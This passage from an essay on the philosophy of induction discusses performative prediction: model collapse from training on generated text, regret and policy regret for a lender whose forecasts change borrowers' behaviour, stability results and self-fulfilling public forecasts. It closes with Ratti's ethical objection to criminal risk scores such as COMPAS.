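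Common features drift too. Suppose each model learns only the average sentence length, from 10,000 sentences whose lengths have a standard deviation of ten words. The first model's average will typically be off by about 0.1 words. If every later model trains only on 10,000 sentences generated by the previous model, the errors accumulate, and after 100 generations the typical error is about one word.

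Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this chain is unlike normal practice, because developers add generated text to the original data instead of replacing it. In the example, each new batch then makes up a smaller share of the total, so its sampling error matters less. After k batches, the variance of the average is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/k²) × the variance from one batch.

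This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the typical error stays below 0.13 words however many generations follow. The error also levels off, at about 0.23 words, if a tenth of each training set is new human text and the rest comes from the latest model.

Hardt (2026) studies whether such a chain can also correct an error that was there from the start. Let P_t be the model's probabilities for the next word after t rounds, P* the probabilities in human text, and λ the share of the training data that comes from the latest model. If the model fits its data perfectly, then

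P_(t+1) − P* = λ(P_t − P*).

With 10% human text, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so about 35% of it is left after ten rounds. The error still tends to zero if the share of human text shrinks towards zero, provided that the shares sum to infinity over all rounds. For example, shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove all the error, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on never remove more than half of it.

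Keeping all the old data protects against collapse, but it also makes early mistakes last much longer. If 10% of each new batch is human-written and the developer keeps all the data, Hardt's result implies that the remaining error falls roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. Cutting the error to a tenth then requires about ten billion times as many rounds. If the developer discards old generated text instead, the same reduction takes about 22 rounds.

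Hardt's theorem is consistent with the collapse experiments because it assumes unlimited data, which leaves out the sampling errors that cause collapse. With no human text, Hardt's model never changes, whereas the models in the 2024 experiments got worse. The sentence-length example includes sampling errors and still supports the same remedy, a steady supply of human text. But both calculations assume that human text stays the same, and people who read a lot of generated text may start to write differently.

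### What a monitor of accuracy would miss

The cases fall into three kinds, and some systems belong to more than one.

| Kind of feedback | Cases | Effect on measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling: acting on a forecast makes it come true | Withdrawing treatment; displaying a video prominently; raising the price of a loan; training on generated text | Can stay high or improve, especially after retraining |
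| Self-defeating: acting on a forecast prevents the outcome | Follow-up care; extra help for pupils; patrols that deter burglars; payment holidays | Falls, often because the action worked |
| Selectively observed: acting on a forecast decides which outcomes anyone records | Crimes that only a patrol would find; videos that nobody sees; rejected loan applicants | Reflects only the recorded cases |

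Monitoring accuracy would miss much of the self-fulfilling feedback. In the cancer example, the typical error becomes smaller when doctors stop treating people, so someone who bet on larger errors would lose money. The same applies to a language model if its developer tests it on recent internet text, because some of that text resembles the model's output. Testing it on text people wrote before such models existed would reveal the drift.

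The monitor would also miss harmful selective observation, because it receives no data on the errors that matter. Patrols could find crime in every place where it was predicted, and the police department would still know nothing about crime elsewhere.

Self-defeating forecasts do set off the alarm, but it can be misleading. In the readmission example, the forecasts are least accurate when the fewest patients return, and retraining in response would cause the other 80 to return. The hospital would do better to count returning patients as well as forecast errors. In the cancer example, counting deaths would show a rise from 100 to 120 per 200 patients, but the arrival of sicker patients could also cause such a rise. To tell the difference, the hospital would need to compare its patients with similar patients whose doctors had not seen the predictions.

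## Which justifications survive feedback

A hospital that compares its patients with similar patients whose doctors never saw the predictions is trying to estimate what would have happened without the model. Schurz's bound on meta-induction doesn't cover such alternatives, because regret compares forecasters only on the outcomes that occurred. If borrowers respond to forecasts, a rival's forecasts would have led to different outcomes. Feedback therefore weakens the optimality view most, although the other four positions have to change too.

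### Regret when borrowers react

The lender whose default rate is 0.1 + 0.5θ loses 0.16 per loan at the stable prediction of 0.20. No other constant prediction would have lost less on the same outcomes, so its expected regret is zero. But if it had always predicted zero, it would have lost only 0.10 per loan. Regret doesn't include this avoidable loss of 0.06 per loan because it compares predictions on the same outcomes.

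Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that does. Let f_t(x_1, ..., x_t) be the loss in round t, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. If X_1, X_2 and so on are the learner's choices, its policy regret after T rounds is

expected value of Σ f_t(X_1, ..., X_t) − min_y Σ f_t(y, ..., y).

The second sum is the loss the learner would have had by choosing y from the start, with the world reacting to y throughout. Ordinary regret instead keeps the world's reactions to the learner's own choices. Arora and colleagues describe its benchmark as a player who secretly plays one sequence while the adversary reacts to another. The lender's policy regret is 0.06 per loan, or 60 over 1,000 loans.

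Following past success can even increase the lender's loss. Suppose its pool contains two methods with equal weights, one that always predicts zero and one that always predicts 0.20. The average forecast is 0.10, so 15% of borrowers default and the expected loss is 0.13. On those outcomes the zero method loses 0.15 and the other loses 0.13, so weight moves to the higher forecast. Prices go up, more borrowers default, and the zero method does even worse. The forecast approaches 0.20 and the loss rises to 0.16, whereas shifting the weight to the zero method would have lowered it to 0.10. Schurz's bound holds throughout, but the lender now has little reason to care about the comparison it makes.

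*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret. The lender's case is a counterexample. A lender that always predicts zero has no policy regret, but 10% of its borrowers default, and a forecast of 0.10 would have lost 0.09 instead of 0.10 on the same outcomes. Anyone judging the lender by its records would therefore advise it to raise its forecast.

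Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every possible reaction. Suppose a high price in the first month damages the lender's reputation so badly that it loses the maximum on every later loan, whatever it charges. Every price does equally badly on the outcomes that occurred, so ordinary regret is zero, although a lender that started with a low price would have lost nothing. Learning can't prevent this, because the lender has to set its first price before it has any evidence, and in another market a low first price might cause the same losses.

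The learner can do better if people forget its earlier choices. It can hold each choice for a block of rounds and treat the block's average loss as a single result. Only the first few rounds of each block then reflect earlier choices. With ten options, a million rounds and people who remember one round back, blocks of 18 rounds keep policy regret below about 0.11 per round. With only 1,000 rounds, the bound exceeds 1, which is too high to rule anything out.

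### What low regret still achieves

Low ordinary regret leads to stability, whatever the distribution map. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove this in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* for a lender that deploys models θ_1 to θ_T in turn, choosing them with any deterministic algorithm that has low regret on the recorded outcomes. The lender keeps all T models and picks one at random whenever it needs a prediction. On the data this mixture produces, no single model's expected loss is lower than the mixture's by more than the total regret divided by T.

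The proof uses the fact that, on average, the mixture produces the same data as the T deployments did. The lender fixed each model before seeing that round's outcomes, so luck in the outcomes averages out and only the regret remains. Regret bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the outcomes after seeing the model, so they cover borrowers who react to the model.

The lender described earlier, which had no stable prediction, offers payment holidays when it predicts a default rate of 15% or more, and these cut the rate from 20% to 10%. If it refits to all its past loans every month, its prediction rises while it is below 15%, because borrowers without holidays default at 20%, and falls when it is 15% or more, because borrowers with holidays default at 10%. The predictions settle close to 15%, with half on each side. Overall, 15% of borrowers default, so no other prediction would better fit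 the combined data from months with and without holidays.

That is a poor result for the borrowers, because a third fewer of them would default if the lender always predicted exactly 15% and so always offered the holidays. That forecast would be five points too high, but its expected loss would be 0.093, compared with 0.128 for the mixture. Farina and Perdomo give an example where the stable mixture is also optimal, but they acknowledge that stable solutions can have the highest possible performative risk. They leave open what conditions would make stable solutions optimal.

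The method may also need many deployments. For a general convex loss, coming within ε of stability can take deploying on the order of 1/ε² models. In their work on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo reduce this to about d × ln(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters. For ten parameters and ε = 0.01, that is about 46 deployments instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Each deployment shows in which direction the loss would fall, so the lender can discard a large part of the remaining candidates. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better at high accuracy. If each result took two years, 46 deployments would still take the lender about 92 years.

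The guarantee requires a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, so it does not cover most neural networks. For one non-convex loss, every mixture falls short of stability by at least 0.25.

The guarantee holds for any distribution map, but it relies on the map staying fixed until next year. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to data that depend in any way on the whole history of deployments, but the extended result covers only the models already deployed and the data that occurred. This is equivalent to ordinary regret. The lender that ruined its reputation in the first month meets this standard perfectly while losing the maximum on every loan.

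### Whether a public forecast can be right

If people react continuously to a public forecast, a fixed-point argument shows that some forecast will come true. The argument comes from *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954), which applied it to market prices, and from Simon, who applied it to election polls. It shows that such a forecast exists, but not what it is. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters would have to know the whole reaction function, including how far the public believes them. Suppose the price of wheat will be 12 minus half the price that farmers expect on average, because farmers who expect a high price plant more. If everyone believes the forecast, the correct one is 8. If half the farmers ignore it and expect 6, the correct forecast is 8.4, and announcing 8 leads to a price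 of 8.5. In Palacio-Vera's model, forecasters don't need to know how many people believe them if a correct unpublished forecast is possible and enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they think will be busy.

Later results were mixed. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless it uses a very narrow class of data. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, found that when players all act on the same public forecast of how the game will go, and a suitable algorithm produces that forecast, their play approaches a mixture of Nash equilibria. These are patterns of play where nobody gains by changing only their own action.

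Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to find a correct forecast efficiently, even when people's reactions jump. He judges forecasts by a set of tests. Each test is a function c(x, p) of a person's features x and the forecast p, with values between −1 and 1, and the forecasts pass if

|expected value of c(x, p) × (outcome − p)| ≤ ε.

A test that always equals 1 requires the average forecast to match the average outcome, which was the standard in 1954. A test that equals 1 for self-employed people and 0 for everyone else requires the two averages to match among self-employed people.

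One working algorithm keeps a tally of its past errors, weighted by how similar each past case is to the present one. It picks a forecast at which the tally is zero, or it forecasts 1 if the tally there shows that past forecasts were too low, or 0 if the tally there shows that they were too high. The next error then cannot reinforce the earlier ones, whatever the outcome. The final forecaster chooses at random among the rules the algorithm used. The tally must vary continuously with the forecast, but people's reactions need not. Simon had to make an assumption about voters, while Perdomo needs continuity only in tests that the forecaster chooses. With a million cases, the errors on 100 tests are all below about 0.021, with 95% confidence. However, the algorithm must receive each outcome before it makes the next forecast, which isn't possible for a lender.

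These forecasts can pass every such test and still be as bad as possible. In Perdomo's example, the probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. If a forecaster alternates at random between 50% and very slightly more, the event happens half the time. The expected squared loss is about 0.25, and an observer would conclude that the event was a matter of chance. Yet a forecast of zero would have made the probability 1% and the loss 0.01. A forecast of 100% would have had the same loss but made the event almost certain. If the event is default, the lender therefore cannot choose between these two forecasts by prediction loss alone.

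### What the lender has to know about reactions

On the Bayesian view, borrowers from before and after a deployment are no longer exchangeable, because their order carries information about which model was in use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted before the lender used its model, and 150 of 1,000 afterwards. A lender that treats all 2,000 as exchangeable will forecast a 12.5% chance of default for the next borrower, whatever price it plans to charge. Partial exchangeability, which groups borrowers by the prices they faced, fits the case better. For prices the lender has never charged, the forecast will then depend heavily on the prior that links the groups. The lender also cannot work out the probability of default before choosing a forecast, because the probability depends on the forecast.

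Defenders of the local view need facts about how people respond. The lender knows how its forecasts affect prices because it wrote the pricing rule. How borrowers react to those prices is harder to know, and *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that uncertainty about a reaction changes the best forecast. Suppose the lender wants to forecast the overall default rate with the smallest squared error. If it knows that the feedback coefficient is 0.5, it should forecast 20%, which will be right. If the coefficient is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, its best forecast is 16%, even though it expects 18% of borrowers to default at that forecast. A higher forecast would magnify the effect of the uncertain coefficient, so the lender accepts some bias to get a smaller squared error on average.

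Finding a good model, rather than just a stable one, also requires local facts. According to Farina and Perdomo, every known method for finding a performatively optimal model makes significant assumptions about the distribution map, for instance that predictions affect outcomes but not features. The lender can reach stability without knowing how borrowers react, but needs that knowledge to reach the lowest performative risk.

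The invariance view can still hold under feedback if the model's influence is counted among the causes. The relationship between income, price and default may stay the same even though the relationship between income and default changes whenever prices do. Perdomo makes a similar assumption, that one fixed rule determines the probabilities of the outcome from a person's features and the forecast.

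The lender can learn such a rule only if it has charged similar people different prices. Similarly, the hospital could not learn what follow-up care did once every high-risk patient received it. Cut-offs can stop retraining from settling, but they can also provide useful evidence. If a school gives extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60%, pupils at 59% and 61% are nearly alike apart from the help, so comparing them gives an estimate of its effect. If loan applicants also change their details to get a better score, the lender has to model that reaction as well as include the price.

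### Success that the method produced

Feedback gives the sceptic a new kind of example. If a lender predicts that 20% of its borrowers will default each year, and 20% do, its records seem to confirm the forecast, even though the forecast helped to cause the defaults. This weakens Schurz's premise that induction has the best record so far, at least where people acted on the forecasts. The premise still has plenty of support from forecasts that don't affect their outcomes, such as those of eclipses and tides.

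The example adds less to the sceptic's case than it seems to. Anyone willing to learn from experience can vary the forecasts and see whether the outcomes change with them. A sceptic who rejects learning from experience already has Hume's argument and doesn't need the example. Feedback can even help the lender, because keeping to a stable prediction stops its own price changes from making next year's data differ from this year's. The lender then helps to make P and Q match, though the match will last only if borrowers keep reacting as they did.

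### Predictions and people's freedom to change

Ratti objects to the uniformity principle on ethical grounds. Most debate about the ethics of machine learning concerns the choices that narrow down the possible models, such as which features and measures of error to use. One example is the dispute over COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the software wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The software's developer replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates, regardless of race.

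Ratti thinks this debate overlooks a more basic problem, the software's assumption that defendants will act as similar people have acted before. He sees no harm in the same kind of assumption when biologists use it to find where cells begin copying a gene. But he argues that applying it to people makes it pointless for them to reflect on their past and treats their future as settled, when they may plan to live differently. He concludes that anyone who wants to promote people's freedom to an open future should not use machine learning for such decisions.

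A defendant's future is still open after a forecast. If 60% of similar defendants reoffended, 40% did not, and this defendant may be like the 40%. The harm comes from what a court does with the forecast. If judges detain everyone with a high score, those who would not have reoffended cannot show it, and the mistake never appears in the records. For decisions like these, feedback is a better argument for Ratti's conclusion than the uniformity principle is.

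The same principle can also serve the opposite purpose. Perdomo calls the influence of social predictions "a feature, not a bug", because they are made to change things for the better. A school that predicts who will drop out assumes that, without help, a pupil would do as similar pupils did. It then offers help to prevent that outcome, so the forecast gives the pupil more options. This argument does not cover a score that a court uses only to decide whom to detain. It also does not settle who should choose the goal, and pupils may have plans that the school does not share.

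Ratti suggests that courts could instead consider whether a defendant sincerely regrets the crime, what plans they have, and whether poverty led them to it. Using these factors to forecast conduct also relies on uniformity, since regret is a reason to expect better conduct only if people who felt it have tended to reform. He makes a stronger argument that risk scores shift a court's focus from what the defendant deserves to controlling crime. What someone deserves depends largely on what they have already done, so even a perfectly accurate forecast would not determine it.
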